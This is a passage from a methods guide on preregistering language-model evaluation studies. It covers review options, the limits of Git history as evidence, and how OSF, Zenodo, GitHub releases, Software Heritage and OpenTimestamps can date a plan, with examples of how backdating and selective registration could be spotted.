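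The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on aligning AI with human values, began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. It reviews finished papers, and its announced policies don't include a track for plans. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model disappeared. They decline evaluations of a model's behaviour that make no theoretical or conceptual advance, so they would probably turn away the invented study. They want more negative results, but their examples are mostly theoretical, such as impossibility theorems and counterexamples to claimed guarantees.

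Posting the plan on a public forum is quicker. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the founders of the AI Alignment Forum, who hoped that a forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" than a journal. The founders of the Alignment Journal, however, describe feedback on forums as extremely uneven, with little deep expert review of anything except the most popular posts. An unknown researcher's plan is unlikely to be among those, and if it gets no comments, a reader can't tell whether experts approved of it or never read it.

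A researcher can get around this by asking one qualified person to criticise the plan and sign the comments. The Alignment Journal has proposed paying reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, which gives an idea of a fair price. At those rates, a review of a five-page plan would cost between $200 and $700, many times the price of the experiment. Friends and fellow researchers may review the plan for free, but readers should then know about the connection.

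The critic should receive the plan, the pilot results and the analysis script, and any payment should not depend on approval. Before collecting data, the researcher should publish the critic's comments next to the final plan and explain why they rejected any objections. Readers can then contact the critic to confirm what happened. An AI reviewer is a cheap first step, and the journal's founders mention a service that charges $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour. It may well find the problem with refusals. But its approval gives readers less assurance than a person's, because the researcher could run it repeatedly and publish only the most favorable report.

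| Route | Wait before the study | Cost | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI Registered Reports | Often several months | Free | Review of the plan and of adherence to it, with acceptance whatever the results | May lack reviewers who know the field |
| Alignment Journal | None | Free | Expert review of the finished paper | No review of the plan |
| Named critic | One to four weeks | Up to about $700 | Signed objections from someone qualified | No promise of publication |
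| Forum post | As long as the researcher chooses | Free | A chance for anyone to object | Perhaps no competent reader |

### Reviewing a plan before the model disappears

PCI Registered Reports estimates four to eight weeks for the first round of review, but most plans need more than one round. Four plans that it accepted in July 2024 went through two or three rounds and took four to eight months. That is a small sample, and none was about AI. The service also closes to submissions for two months in summer, and its *End of year closure* (2024) announced another break of six weeks.

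If models kept coming out at the rate Thomas and colleagues saw, between 8 and 16 new ones eligible for their test would be released while reviewers considered a plan. The provider might also withdraw the model named in the plan. The researcher could ask for scheduled review, which means submitting a one-page summary, booking reviewers for a date at least six weeks away and writing the full plan in the meantime. This speeds up only the first round of review.

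A plan is safer if the researcher can still carry it out after waiting for review. The researcher could use a downloadable model and keep a copy of the file, or register a rule for choosing the model, such as "the newest version of examplechat on the day of acceptance". The judge model needs a similar rule. A new version may behave differently from the one in the pilot, so the researcher should allow for a smaller effect than the pilot found. PCI Registered Reports also lets researchers publish several papers from one approved plan if they specify in advance how they will divide it. The researcher could plan the same test on the next three versions of a model and go through first-stage review only once.

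A finding about a single version of a chat model is probably not worth a six-month wait. For the invented study, two weeks of review by a named critic would be a better use of time. A registered report makes more sense when the claim should outlast the model, such as a claim that a type of safeguard works on models from several companies, or when a company would rely on the answer.

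## What a Git history shows about when the plan was written

After receiving the critic's comments, the researcher in the invented study will probably save the final plan in the project's Git repository. The repository's history can prove only in a narrow sense that the plan came before the results. Most readers want to know whether the researcher had seen any results when writing the plan, and the history can't rule that out.

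### What a commit contains

According to Git's documentation, a commit records the complete state of the project's files, the ID of the previous commit (its parent), a message, and an author and a committer, each with a date. The author wrote the change and the committer saved it, so for a lone researcher they are usually the same person. The commit's ID is a hash of all this information.

Git includes the parent's ID in what it hashes, so each commit's ID depends on every earlier commit. Suppose a researcher commits the plan, then some code, then the results. If they later change one number in the plan commit, Git creates a new commit with a new ID. The code commit still lists the old plan commit as its parent, so Git has to replace it too, and then the results commit. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, call this a "snowball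 effect". Anyone who wrote down the original ID of the results commit can therefore detect a change to any earlier commit by comparing that ID with the current one.

The same chain establishes the order of the commits. Nobody can work out a commit's ID before its contents exist, and the ID is too long to guess. So if the results commit descends from the plan commit, the plan commit must have come first.

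This conclusion covers only the order of the commits, and the results may be older than the commit that contains them. A researcher could run the study, write a plan to match the results, commit the plan, and commit the results one second later. The commits would be in the correct order, but the plan would be worthless as a preregistration. The hashes also can't show how much time passed between the two commits, so a reader has to rely on the dates for that.

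### Where the dates come from

Git takes both dates from the clock of the computer on which the user makes the commit, and the user can replace them with any others. Git's *Date Formats* lists the accepted ways to write them. Three lines are enough to backdate a plan:

```
export GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="2026-10-05T10:00:00"
export GIT_COMMITTER_DATE="2026-10-05T10:00:00"
git commit -m "Register plan"
```

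MITRE's *Spoof Version Control System Commit Metadata*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes how attackers use these settings to make malicious software look as though someone has maintained it for years. The software developer Cassidy Williams mentions harmless reasons to use them, such as moving old code into Git from another system, correcting a time zone, and wanting the activity chart on a profile page to look a certain way.

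Git accepts implausible dates. In *Escaping the Time Pit*, Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2021) searched 23 million commits and found 4,677 dated midnight on 1 January 1970 and a few dated in future years, including 2037. They also confirmed 18,762 commits dated earlier than one of their parents. Many of these came from software tools, and they suspect that wrong clocks and time zones explain most of the small discrepancies. An out-of-order date is therefore weak evidence of backdating. Anyone who invents a history will choose dates that look right, so having the dates in order doesn't show that a history is honest.

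A plan can also have a misleading date without anyone faking it. Git lets users amend their latest commit, which replaces it with a new one. By default, the new commit keeps the old author date and gets a new committer date, but the ordinary log shows only the author date. In an example from Microsoft's *Git dates*, the two dates are 42 seconds apart and the ordinary log shows the earlier one. If a researcher commits a plan on Monday and amends it on Friday, readers will see only Monday's date unless they run `git log --pretty=fuller`, which shows both dates.

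Rebasing, which rebuilds a series of commits, normally updates the committer dates as well. But one option replaces each committer date with the author date, so even the full log looks untouched. Git's developers warn about this option only because it can put commits out of chronological order.

If the old commits are already on a server, the researcher can replace them with a force push, an upload that overwrites the server's version of the history. Git records such changes in a log called the reflog, but only on the researcher's own computer. Someone who downloads the repository afterwards gets the new history, with no sign that it replaced an earlier one.

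### Two histories that look the same

Suppose that two people run the invented study in October 2026. One is honest, and the other assembles the history afterwards.

| Date | Honest researcher | Dishonest researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Commits the plan and uploads it | Has no plan |
| 6–7 October | Runs the study once | Runs the study with six wordings of the notice |
| 8 October | Commits the results and uploads them | Picks the wording that worked best |
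| 9 October | Does nothing | Writes a plan for that wording, commits it with the date 5 October, commits the results with the date 8 October, and uploads both |
| What a reader sees in the Git log | Plan on 5 October, results on 8 October | Plan on 5 October, results on 8 October |

In both repositories, the results commit descends from the plan commit and the dates are in order. If the files, names, messages and recorded dates were the same in both, the commit IDs would be the same too, because Git computes an ID only from the commit's contents, and nothing in an unsigned commit depends on when someone actually made it.

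A reader who wants to tell these two people apart needs evidence from outside the commits.

### What a signature adds

A researcher can sign a commit with a private key. The signature shows that someone with the key approved the commit, including its dates, but it doesn't show when the commit was made, because the researcher supplied those dates.

A signature helps show who made a commit, because anyone can put any name in an unsigned one. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that users set the author's name on their own computers, and only the person who uploads the commits has to log in to the server. But readers of a one-person study rarely doubt who wrote the plan. A missing signature also shouldn't make them suspicious, since 95.4% of the contributors that Holtgrave and colleagues examined had never signed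 a commit.

Signing is more useful on GitHub because GitHub checks the signature when the commit arrives and records the time. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, nobody can edit this record, and it remains even if the owner later cancels the key. A plan commit that GitHub verified on 5 October must have existed by then, whatever dates the researcher put in it. Readers can see the time by hovering over the "Verified" badge next to the commit.

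GitHub released this feature to everyone in December 2024 (*Persistent commit signature verification is generally available*, 2024). Older commits get a record the next time GitHub checks them, so their recorded time may be years too late, but it can't be too early, which is the error that would matter here. A researcher who doesn't want to set up a key can create the plan commit on GitHub's website, where GitHub signs commits itself.

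### What the hosting service records

GitHub also records pushes, which are uploads of commits. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a page that lists pushes, force pushes and branch deletions, with the account responsible and a comparison of the files before and after. This page would show one push from the honest researcher on 5 October and another on 8 October, whereas the dishonest researcher's two commits would appear together on 9 October.

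Anyone who can read the repository can open this page, though DevClass, a news site for developers, reports that they must be logged in. Before 2023, people had to ask GitHub's support staff for the information, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023). GitHub's instructions give no retention period for the page, so it would be unwise to rely on it being there in five years.

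GitHub also has a public events feed for each public repository, which anyone can read without an account. It includes the time of each push and the commit IDs before and after it. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*, the feed is limited to 300 events from the past 30 days. The limit was 90 days until January 2025. In *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024), GitHub advised people who need older events to export them daily or weekly. An export is useful evidence only if someone other than the researcher makes it, since a researcher could edit their own copy.

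Some researchers also set up GitHub to run an automatic check after every push, for example to confirm that the plan's hash still matches. Each check leaves a dated record, which GitHub used to keep for more than 400 days. In August 2026, GitHub announced in *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026) that it would start deleting these records along with the check's logs, by default after 90 days. If the paper comes out six months after the study, its first readers will be too late to see either the events or the check records.

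Even a permanent record of pushes would not show whether a researcher ran the study before uploading the plan, because GitHub cannot record when the researcher first saw an answer from the model. A registration date has the same limitation.

### How often people rewrite public histories

Rewriting Git history is hard to study because the old history normally disappears. Rapaport and colleagues used Software Heritage, a public archive that visits repositories repeatedly and keeps a copy each time. They searched 111 million Git repositories with at least two visits for commits that were present on one visit and missing on the next. They found rewritten history in 1.22 million repositories, or 1.1%.

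They then traced each rewrite back to the earliest commits it affected. In 76.8% of these commits, files had changed. In another 13.3%, only metadata such as names, messages or dates had changed. About two thirds of this smaller group had a new author date, and about three quarters had a new committer date. Date changes are probably more common than these figures suggest, because the method can't detect a new date if files changed as well.

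The rate was 0.3% for GitHub repositories with at most one star, against 3.3% for those with 1,000 or more. An unknown researcher's repository is more like the first group, so a change to its public history is unusual enough to justify asking why.

The 1.1% is probably an underestimate. The archive can't detect a rewrite made before its first visit or reversed between visits, and several rewrites between two visits look like one. The study also left out 199 million repositories and software packages that the archive had visited fewer than two times. More importantly, it would not count the dishonest researcher in the example, who put the false history together in private and uploaded it once, leaving no earlier public version to compare. The study therefore can't show how often researchers backdate their plans.

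Rapaport and colleagues also released GitHistorian, a free tool that looks up a repository in a database of known rewrites. It lists the commits that disappeared and what changed in them. The database uses data from August 2024, so someone checking a study from 2026 would first need to build a newer one.

### Leaked keys and altered plans

Most rewriting of Git history is innocent. Programmers tidy up their commits before sharing them, automated tools revise their own proposed updates, and people remove secrets. Rapaport and colleagues found about 75,000 repositories where someone had removed files whose names suggested passwords or private keys. A researcher who pays for access to a model could easily commit the API key along with the code by accident.

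Removing the key from the history doesn't make it safe, because archives and other people may already have copies. The owner has to cancel it and get a new one. Rapaport and colleagues point out that once the key is cancelled, there is little reason to rewrite the history. The best approach for a preregistered study is also to cancel the key, delete the file in a new commit, and leave the old commits alone.

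A researcher who has published someone's personal data or a dangerous prompt may have to rewrite the Git history to remove it. They should then add a note that explains what they removed and lists the old and new IDs of the plan commit. The commit's ID will change, but Git also gives each file's contents a separate ID, which stays the same if the contents do. A reader who has the plan file's old ID can therefore confirm that the text of the plan did not change.

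A rewrite of the Git history should worry a reader if it changes the plan, its dates or its position relative to the results, or if it removes a failed run. People do sometimes retroactively alter documents that others rely on. Rapaport and colleagues found such changes to licence files in 32,169 repositories. Where they could identify the licence both before and after, 14% of the changes replaced it with a completely different one.

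### Habits that preserve the evidence

The researcher should make the repository public before committing the plan, so that other people and archives can copy it. The researcher then puts the plan and the files it names, such as the questions, prompts and analysis script, in a separate commit, signs it, and pushes it before making the first call to the model. If the researcher pushes the plan only after the study is over, GitHub's date for the push can't show that the plan was written first.

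After that, the researcher should only add to the history. Any correction to the plan goes into a new commit with a message that explains it, and the results go into later commits. Ideally, the researcher pushes the raw answers as soon as the model produces them, before running the analysis.

Squashing, which combines several commits into one, is particularly harmful because it can put the plan and results in the same commit, so the history no longer shows which came first. GitHub offers to squash commits when it merges proposed changes, and its "rebase and merge" button replaces the original commits with modified, unsigned copies. A lone researcher can avoid both by committing directly to the main branch.

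GitHub can also protect a branch by refusing force pushes to it. The owner can switch this protection off, so it mainly prevents accidents. Without it, an honest researcher might replace the plan commit with one careless command and have no way to prove that the change was innocent.

Finally, the researcher should email the full ID of the plan commit to someone else on the day they make the commit, so that a second person has a dated copy. The critic who reviewed the plan is a good choice. Readers who don't know the critic will want a date from a source they can check for themselves, such as OpenTimestamps, Software Heritage or an immutable GitHub release.

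## Getting an outside date for the plan

An email to the critic will persuade only readers who trust the critic. Several free services can give a plan a date that strangers can check. One is OpenTimestamps, created by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd. He explains that a timestamp proves only that a file existed before a certain time, so it sets the latest date on which the researcher could have finished the plan. It doesn't show who wrote the plan or whether the researcher had already run the study.

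A date is also of little use if readers can't find the plan or if the plan later disappears. *Comparison of Preregistration Platforms* (Haroz, 2022) sets three minimum requirements for a preregistration: a timestamp, a registry and persistence. The Open Science Framework (OSF) and Zenodo, a general research archive, met all three, while GitHub and AsPredicted did not. These verdicts are partly out of date because Zenodo has since made it easier to change a recent record and GitHub has introduced releases that nobody can change.

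### The Open Science Framework

The Center for Open Science, an American charity, runs the OSF. Its *Introduction to OSF* explains that the service is free and that a person without an institution can sign up with an ordinary account or an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers. No moderator reads the plan unless the researcher submits it to a registry run by a particular research community.

An OSF registration is a frozen copy that nobody can edit or delete, according to the help page *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's*. Researchers can add an update, which highlights the changes, but they cannot replace the files or correct the title. To fix a misspelled title, they have to withdraw the registration and submit a new one with a later date.

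After the researcher submits the plan, the OSF emails them a link. The registration takes effect when they click it, or after 48 hours if they do nothing, as *Submit Your Draft Registration* describes. Until then, they can cancel the submission and turn it back into a draft. They should therefore click the link before making the first call to the model.

The researcher can publish the plan immediately or keep it private until a chosen date up to four years away. A public plan can't become private again, but the researcher can withdraw it. According to *Withdraw a Registration*, withdrawal removes the plan and its files, but readers can still see the title, description, contributors, dates of registration and withdrawal, and any reason the researcher gave.

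The OSF is also phasing out projects, its workspaces for files. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*, users can't create new projects from 16 November 2026, and existing ones become read-only after 19 February 2027. Registrations continue, including private ones, but researchers need to put new code and data somewhere else, such as GitHub or Zenodo, and link to them, as the center's *OSF Project Changes* advises.

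Under older OSF instructions in *Create a Preregistration*, researchers could attach analysis scripts to the form, but someone registering now should not depend on this. Pasting the hash of each file into the text of the plan is safer, because readers can then check that they have the right files, wherever the files are stored.

The Center for Open Science says that keeping the old OSF running would have cost $4 million to $5 million a year, which it could not expect to raise. It has promised to keep public records available, but the funding problem is still a good reason to have proof of a plan's date that doesn't depend on one charity's budget.

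### AsPredicted

The Wharton Credibility Lab's *Making Open Research Easy* describes AsPredicted as one of several free tools that the University of Pennsylvania lab offers researchers. AsPredicted produces a time-stamped PDF with its own web address, which stays private until an author publishes it. After that, nobody can modify the PDF and the site backs it up automatically, according to *Three in One for Open Science* (2025), a guide from the German economics library ZBW.

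A private plan on AsPredicted can stay hidden indefinitely. An older version of the site's home page listed "private forever" as an option. ZBW's *AsPredicted* notes that the site also has no searchable directory, so even a public plan is hard to find without its address. A reader who opens one plan can't look up what else the researcher registered.

People without an institution may also have trouble opening an account. AsPredicted shares accounts with ResearchBox, the lab's site for storing data and code. New ResearchBox users can't sign up with an anonymous address, such as a Gmail address, although they can switch to one after verification (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026, *OSF Will Stop Accepting Your Research Files, You Can Use ResearchBox Instead*). A researcher who has only a Gmail address should check whether AsPredicted will accept it before planning a study around the site.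 An address at the researcher's own domain might work, since ResearchBox gives storage, with a low starting limit, to people whose addresses don't belong to a research institution.

The OSF is usually the better choice for a lone researcher because anyone can open an account, plans can stay private only for a limited time, and withdrawing a plan leaves a record.

### Zenodo and its 30-day window

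The physics laboratory CERN hosts Zenodo, which accepts almost any kind of research file. Since December 2025, owners have been able to change or delete the files in a record for 30 days after publication without asking anyone, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025). After that, an owner who wants to delete a record has to give Zenodo's staff a reason. A deleted record leaves a placeholder page, so links to it still work.

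This rule helps people who upload the wrong dataset, but it weakens Zenodo as proof of a plan's date. The example study takes two days, so a dishonest researcher could upload a plan on 5 October, look at the results on 8 October and replace the file that afternoon. Unless Zenodo keeps a public trace of the old file, readers would see a plan that appears to be three days older than the results.

*Can I edit records after they have been published?* explains that owners can also edit the metadata, such as the title and authors, at any time. The metadata include a publication date that the owner types in, so readers should rely on the date Zenodo created the record.

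An honest researcher can solve the problem by publishing the file's hash somewhere else on the same day. Zenodo is then a good place to store the plan and, later, the results. It lets owners restrict access to a record or embargo it for a chosen period, as *Element 5* mentions.

Zenodo's *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* allows AI as a tool but requires every deposit to rest on research that its authors conducted. A plan that a researcher designed and an AI assistant helped write should be acceptable, but a plan for a study that an AI agent designed and will run by itself might not be.

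### GitHub releases and Software Heritage

A GitHub release is a published version of a repository. It has a tag that names one particular commit, and it can include attached files. The owner can move the tag or replace the files later unless they have turned on immutable releases, an option available to all owners since October 2025.

GitHub also creates a signed record of each immutable release, called an attestation. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases*, the attestation contains the tag, the commit's hash and the attached files. Readers can use it to confirm that their copy of the plan matches the published one, including with tools outside GitHub, according to GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available*. GitHub does not list a date among the contents, so readers have to rely on the publication time that GitHub records to find out when the release appeared.

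The researcher must turn the setting on before publishing, because older releases stay changeable unless the owner republishes them. GitHub recommends creating a draft and attaching all the files before publishing. Turning the setting off later does not unlock existing releases.

The owner of an immutable GitHub release can still delete the release and then its tag. They can't use the same tag name again, even if they delete the whole repository and create a new one with the same name. A researcher therefore can't replace the release "plan-v1" with a different "plan-v1", but can make it disappear. GitHub promises to block the old name but doesn't promise to keep the attestation available, so it is best to save a copy of the attestation along with the files.

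Software Heritage, the archive that Rapaport and colleagues used to find rewritten histories, keeps a copy that the researcher doesn't control. Anyone can ask it to save a public repository. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it usually copies repositories from well-known hosts such as GitHub within a few hours, but a person must first approve requests for unfamiliar hosts, which can take a few days. The archive also revisits repositories on its own, on average every few days to every couple of weeks. That is too irregular for dating a plan, so the researcher should request a save right after pushing the plan commit.

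Software Heritage dates each visit to a repository by its own clock, not by the dates in the commits. It assigns an identifier to every file, folder and commit, and to the state of the repository at each visit. According to the archive, a commit's identifier contains the same hash that Git uses, so a reader can quickly match the archived plan to the researcher's repository. The archived copy stays the same even if the researcher later deletes or rewrites the repository. The archive accepts only public repositories, so it can't be used for a plan that has to stay private.

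### Signed tokens from a timestamping authority

Companies that sign contracts or software often use an older method, the 2001 internet standard RFC 3161. The researcher's computer sends the hash of the plan to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs all of this with its private key, and sends back a small file called a token. A reader hashes the plan, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the signature against the authority's public certificate.

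The time in a timestamp token is usually accurate to about a second, which is far more precise than a preregistration needs. Some timestamping authorities are free, while others charge, for example for tokens with a particular legal status. The authority never sees the plan, but readers have to trust it to keep accurate time and protect its signing key. A token is stronger evidence of a date than the researcher's own signature, because someone else holds the key. But anyone who stole that key could backdate tokens, and old tokens become harder to verify once the authority's certificate has expired.

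### How OpenTimestamps works

OpenTimestamps replaces the authority with the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that many computers store and check. The ledger consists of blocks of transactions, and each block has a short header that includes the time. If a header depends on the exact contents of a plan, the plan must have existed before the block.

The software first computes the plan's SHA-256 hash, which is always 64 characters long. It does this on the researcher's computer, so the plan is never uploaded. It then adds a random value to the hash, hashes the result and sends this second hash to a server.

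A Bitcoin transaction for every file would be expensive, so the server combines all the hashes that arrive in the same second. Suppose it receives four hashes, A, B, C and D. Writing H for the hash function, it computes H(AB) and H(CD), and then a root

R = H(H(AB) H(CD)).

Changing any of the four would change R. To prove that B is part of R, the researcher needs only A and H(CD). A reader joins A to B and hashes them, then joins the result to H(CD) and hashes again, and should get R. Doubling the number of files adds one step, so a proof for one of 10,000 files takes 14 steps. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.

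The server can combine these roots the same way before it places the final root in a Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin then combines all the transactions in a block into another tree and puts that tree's root in the block's header. The researcher gets a small proof file that lists every step from the plan to the header. To verify the proof, a reader's software hashes the plan and replays the steps. If one character of the plan has changed, the final value won't match the root in the header. In one of Todd's examples, the proof for a file containing only the words "Hello World!" leads to block 358,391, from 28 May 2015.

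Todd estimates that the time in a header is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizeable minority of the people who create blocks try to falsify it, and almost certainly accurate to within a day. This is precise enough if the researcher waits a day before starting the study, but not if they timestamp the plan at noon and have all the results by one o'clock.

The researcher gets a pending proof in about a second. It contains only the steps as far as the server and a note that the server will place the root in a transaction, which usually takes a few hours. The researcher then runs `ots upgrade` to download the remaining steps and complete the proof. If the server shut down before then, the researcher could be left with a file that proves nothing, but the software reduces this risk by using at least two servers. Readers can check a complete proof without any of the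 servers.

OpenTimestamps is free and needs no account. Its four default servers rely on donations, according to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*. Readers don't have to trust the people who run the servers, because they can withhold service but can't forge a proof. For the strictest check, a reader needs their own copy of the Bitcoin software. Checking a proof on the project's website is easier but requires trusting the website.

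OpenTimestamps stores only a root hash on the blockchain. Nobody can recover the plan from that hash, or even tell that a plan exists, so OpenTimestamps does not serve as a registry. The researcher has to keep both the proof and the exact file, because some programs silently change the line endings in a text file, which changes its hash, and the proof then no longer matches.

Such a proof would have covered the five days between freezing and registering the questions in the fake-citation study described in the first section.

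### Timestamping a Git commit

OpenTimestamps can also timestamp signed Git commits. Git normally calls GnuPG to sign a commit, but the researcher can set it to call a small OpenTimestamps program instead. That program creates the usual signature, timestamps it and adds the proof to the end. In Todd's example, from one of the project's own releases, the signature is dated 2:40 a.m. and the Bitcoin proof 2:45. People without OpenTimestamps can still read and verify such commits.

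This is convenient for programmers who sign every commit, but it can make a preregistration harder to verify later. The commit usually contains a pending proof. Git includes the signature when it computes the commit's ID, so the researcher can't replace the pending proof with the complete one without changing the ID. Readers then have to get the missing steps from a server, which may no longer exist.

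Most Git repositories still identify files with SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The signature covers the text of the commit, which identifies the project's files only by a SHA-1 hash. The timestamp is therefore only as strong as SHA-1, even though OpenTimestamps uses SHA-256.

The known attacks let someone prepare two files with the same hash in advance, get one timestamp that covers both, and later show whichever file suits the results. They don't let anyone write a new plan that matches an old commit ID. The two files would need blocks of meaningless data, which would look odd in a plain-text plan, and Git checks for signs of the known attacks, so the risk to readers is small. The researcher can remove it by listing the SHA-256 hash of every file in a text file, often called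 a manifest, and timestamping the manifest. This also solves the pending proof problem, because the proof is then a separate file that the researcher can complete the next day.

### Dating a plan without publishing it

A researcher who has to keep a plan private can still establish its date by publishing only its hash. In the LessWrong post *sealed predictions a solution*, George published the SHA-1 hash of a prediction and promised an article about it later. Once the author publishes the text, anyone can hash it and check that the two hashes match. SHA-256 is a safer choice now, because an author could prepare two predictions with the same SHA-1 hash.

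Someone who guesses a text can confirm the guess by hashing it, even though nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text. If the researcher in the invented study filled in a standard template, a rival who knew the template could write out a plan for each of the 8,640 specifications, hash them all in under a second and see which one matched. The notice about evaluation is a single sentence, so it would also be fairly easy to guess.

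Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents people from working out the plan by testing guesses against the hash. The command `openssl rand -hex 32` produces a 64-character value with 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, far too many to try. OpenTimestamps adds its own random value only after hashing the file. Its proof file still contains the plain hash of the plan, so anyone who receives the proof can test guesses against it.

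The random value can't go into the notice, because it would then become part of the prompt. The easiest solution is to put all the files in one archive, such as a zip file, with a text file containing the random value, and publish the archive's hash. The researcher must keep that exact archive, because archives also store when each file was last modified, so packing the same files again can produce a different hash.

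The same method works for a single dangerous file. The researcher can publish the rest of the plan with the hash of an archive that holds the risky prompts, then show the archive in confidence to a reviewer, who can confirm that the prompts haven't changed.

A hash alone gives readers less assurance than a private registration on the OSF, because the researcher never has to reveal the text and could publish hashes of several plans but reveal only one. An embargoed registration has a title, an author and a date on which the plan becomes public. A hash is most useful as an addition to a registration, or for a plan that the researcher can't safely upload anywhere.

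### Which methods to combine

| Method | Whom readers must trust | Precision | Cost and account | Can the researcher hide, edit or delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSF registration | Center for Open Science | Date of registration | Free; open to anyone | Private for up to four years; updates are visible; withdrawal leaves the title and dates |
| AsPredicted | Wharton Credibility Lab | Time on the PDF | Free; may refuse anonymous email addresses | Can stay private; no edits after publication |
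| Zenodo | Zenodo's staff | Date the record was created | Free; open to anyone | Files can change or disappear for 30 days; later deletion needs a reason |
| GitHub immutable release | GitHub | Time of publication | Free; GitHub account | No edits; the owner can delete it |
| Software Heritage | The archive | Time of the visit, usually hours after a request | Free | Always public; the copy survives if the repository is deleted |
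| RFC 3161 token | The authority that signs it | About a second | Free or paid | The researcher holds the token and can hide it |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network | Two or three hours | Free; no account | The researcher holds the proof and can hide it |

For most studies, the best combination is a public OSF registration and an OpenTimestamps proof. The registration lets readers find and read the plan. The proof still works if the OSF loses its funding or someone questions its records, and it covers the files that the OSF doesn't store. The two are also unlikely to fail for the same reason. A GitHub release adds little to a repository that is already on GitHub, because both depend on the same service.

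The OSF registration matters more than the OpenTimestamps proof. A dishonest researcher is very unlikely to be able to alter the OSF's dates, so the proof is mainly useful if the OSF record is lost. But it is free and takes only a few minutes.

### Dating the plan for the invented study

On the morning of 5 October, the researcher makes a manifest of the plan and the files it names, then timestamps the manifest:

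```
sha256sum plan.md questions.csv system.txt notice.txt judge.txt analysis.py > manifest.txt
ots stamp manifest.txt
```

The second command creates the pending proof, `manifest.txt.ots`. The researcher commits the plan, the other files and the manifest, signs the commit and pushes it to GitHub at 10:00. They then paste the full plan into the OSF form and add the commit ID and the SHA-256 hash of the manifest. They choose to make the registration public immediately and click the link in the email at 10:30. Finally, they ask Software Heritage to save the repository so that there is a copy outside GitHub.

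The next morning, the researcher completes the proof and checks it:

```
ots upgrade manifest.txt.ots
ots verify manifest.txt.ots
```

Suppose the proof leads to a Bitcoin block timestamped 13:10 on 5 October. With a three-hour margin of error, the manifest existed by 16:10 that day. The researcher adds the completed proof to the repository in a new commit and makes the first call to the model at 14:00 on 6 October. That is more than a day after the block's timestamp, so the manifest would almost certainly predate the call even under Todd's more cautious estimate.

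A reader can check all this without contacting the researcher. They compare the plan on the OSF with the one in the repository, hash the files, compare the hashes with the manifest, and verify the proof. If the plan on the OSF and the manifest match the repository, the reader doesn't need Git's dates, so a backdated commit doesn't matter.

The dishonest researcher from the previous section, who wrote the plan on 9 October, could still backdate the commit to 5 October. But the OSF registration would be dated 9 October at the earliest, and so would the Bitcoin block, to within a few hours. To get convincing dates, the researcher would have had to run the six wordings privately before 5 October and then register the best one as if the study were new.

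## Showing that there was one plan and that the results came after it

The OSF registration and the Bitcoin proof show that the plan for the invented study existed by 5 October. They don't show that it was the researcher's only plan, or that no results existed yet. A dishonest researcher can timestamp several contradictory plans and reveal only the one that fits the results, or run the study in private before registering it.

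### Several dated plans

Suppose the researcher wants credit for predicting whether the notice will lower the rate of false answers, increase refusals, and shorten the answers. Three yes-or-no predictions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. The researcher writes and timestamps a plan for each outcome. After the study, they publish the plan that got everything right and delete the other seven. The published plan's timestamp proof is genuine, so a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. Ten predictions would take 1,024 plans, which a short script could write and OpenTimestamps would date for free.

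A researcher can do the same with specifications, though success is less certain. They could date five plans that differ only in the wording of the notice, run them all, and reveal only the one that worked. If the notice had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant drop would be 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%, compared with 2.5% for a single plan.

A researcher could privately hash eight different plans and reveal only the one that matched the results. Readers couldn't tell how many other hashes the researcher had kept private. If the researcher registers the plans publicly under their own name, anyone can search the registry for that name and find all eight. The researcher could register them under false names, but would then have trouble showing that the matching plan was theirs.

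Plans that stay private on a registry are harder to judge. *Pre-registration is a Game Changer* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2021) responds to critics who worry that researchers will register several versions of a study and report only some. It points out that the OSF eventually makes every plan public, so a suspicious reader can wait and then search. AsPredicted, which Simmons and colleagues run, instead checks whether a new plan resembles a recent one. If it does, the author has to bundle the two or delete the earlier one. After about 40,000 submissions, Simmons and colleagues knew of no attempt at this deception, although they had looked for it in the first few years.

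That record is reassuring, but it could miss a plan registered through a second registry or account. Waiting for private plans to become public isn't very practical either, because the OSF lets them stay private for up to four years. If the paper comes out six months after registration, its first readers may have to wait another three and a half years to learn whether there were other plans.

It is best to make the plan public on the day of registration. A researcher who has to keep the text secret can publicly register its hash with a title and their name, so that readers can at least see how many hashes there are. Thomas and colleagues suggest a public registry of all preregistered analyses that use language models, which would make selective reporting harder still.

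### Running the study before registering it

*Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* uses the term "PRARKing" for preregistering after results are known. It says outright fraud of this kind will be easy to conceal, but suggests that milder forms will be more common. *How to Crack Pre-registration* describes a related abuse, "infinite re-experimenting", in which a researcher keeps repeating an experiment under cover of a registration.

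Simmons and colleagues see no problem with unreported pilot studies, because the researcher has to repeat the result in the registered study. This argument works well for experiments on people, where a second study normally has new participants. If the first result was a fluke, the second study has only a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the same direction.

Rerunning a language model on the same questions at temperature 0 produces nearly the same answers, so a fluke will repeat almost every time. A rerun at temperature 1 is a better test because the answers vary. With the variances assumed earlier for the invented study (0.16 from randomness in the answers and 0.03 from differences between questions), a fluke would then recur about 5% of the time on the same questions.

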